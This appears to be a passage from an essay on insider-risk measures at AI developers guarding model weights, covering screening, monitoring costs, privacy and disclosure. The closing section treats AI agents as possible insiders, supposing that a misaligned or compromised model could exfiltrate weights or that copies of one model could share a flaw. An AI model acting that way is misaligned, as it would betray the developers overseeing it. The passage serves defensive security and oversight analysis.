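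Using beliefs this way would do the most damage to the reporting of security problems. Some OpenAI staff told senior leaders and the board that security was too weak, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about Chinese espionage. A manager could easily have called any of them disloyal. At SL4, RAND wants staff to know how to contact someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect improper access involving a senior official. Employees are less likely to use that route if a complaint about their employer counts against them at their next screening.

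The SL5 draft reproduces guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that patterns of disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. The evidence about disaffection is real, but the guidance needs careful handling because an executive who has just lost an argument is a poor judge of whether the other person is disgruntled. A review should start from conduct, such as downloading files unrelated to one's work, and somebody outside the dispute should decide what it means. The company has good reason to investigate an employee who writes that stealing the weights would be justified, because that is a statement about what the employee might do, unlike signing a letter that asks for slower development.

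### The costs of monitoring

Monitoring what people do avoids some of the unfairness of judging their beliefs, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose an automated system wrongly flags 1% of the people it monitors each week. Reviewers would face about 1,000 false alarms a year in a company of 2,000, but only about 10 for a group of 20 custodians, few enough to investigate properly. Close monitoring, like intensive screening, is therefore most useful where few people have access.

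Monitoring can also interfere with research. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the systems that hold the weights. The developer must test and sign all code before it runs there, so an engineer can't write a few lines, run them and immediately try something else. Researchers can still experiment more freely elsewhere on the company's isolated network. RAND's SL4 also gives the security team a veto over product and working arrangements, which would be a large change for companies that compete on speed.

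Privacy law also limits how companies can monitor employees. The draft lists the feasibility of monitoring as an open question in Illinois and in California, where many AI developers are based. NIST warns that using personnel records to guide monitoring could raise significant privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. A company can avoid some of these problems by monitoring the weights more closely than it monitors employees. Recording every attempt to copy a model is less intrusive than reading everyone's private messages, and more relevant to theft.

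Deciding how much to tell staff about the monitoring is harder. RAND recommends telling employees that the company records their use of the weights, which is fair and may deter theft. At SL4 it also recommends some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Secrecy makes these systems harder to evade, but staff who discover them may trust the company less and become more reluctant to report problems. The company would preserve most of the deterrent if it told everyone what kinds of activity it monitors but kept the exact alerts confidential.

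### AI agents with access

Developers increasingly give AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) some of the access employees have. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a misaligned model can create the same risks as a human insider, because the US government's definition of insider risk covers unintentional harm as well as malice. It adds that existing insider programmes have not adapted. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against states to help, but their first draft includes no measures specific to this threat.

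Most questions on a Private SF-86 don't apply to a model, which has no debts, relatives or former employers. The closest thing it has to a work history is its record in tests and earlier use, which may stop being a good guide when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. Apollo Research recommends evaluating models before the government deploys them in high-stakes work, then continuing to evaluate and monitor them.

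Copies of a model also can't be assumed to act independently, as insiders usually are. If 1,000 agents run on the same model, a flaw in one is probably in all of them, so having one copy approve another's request is a much weaker protection than requiring two people to approve it. A limit on how much data can leave the storage system still works, whether the request to copy the weights comes from Daniel or from an agent using his account.
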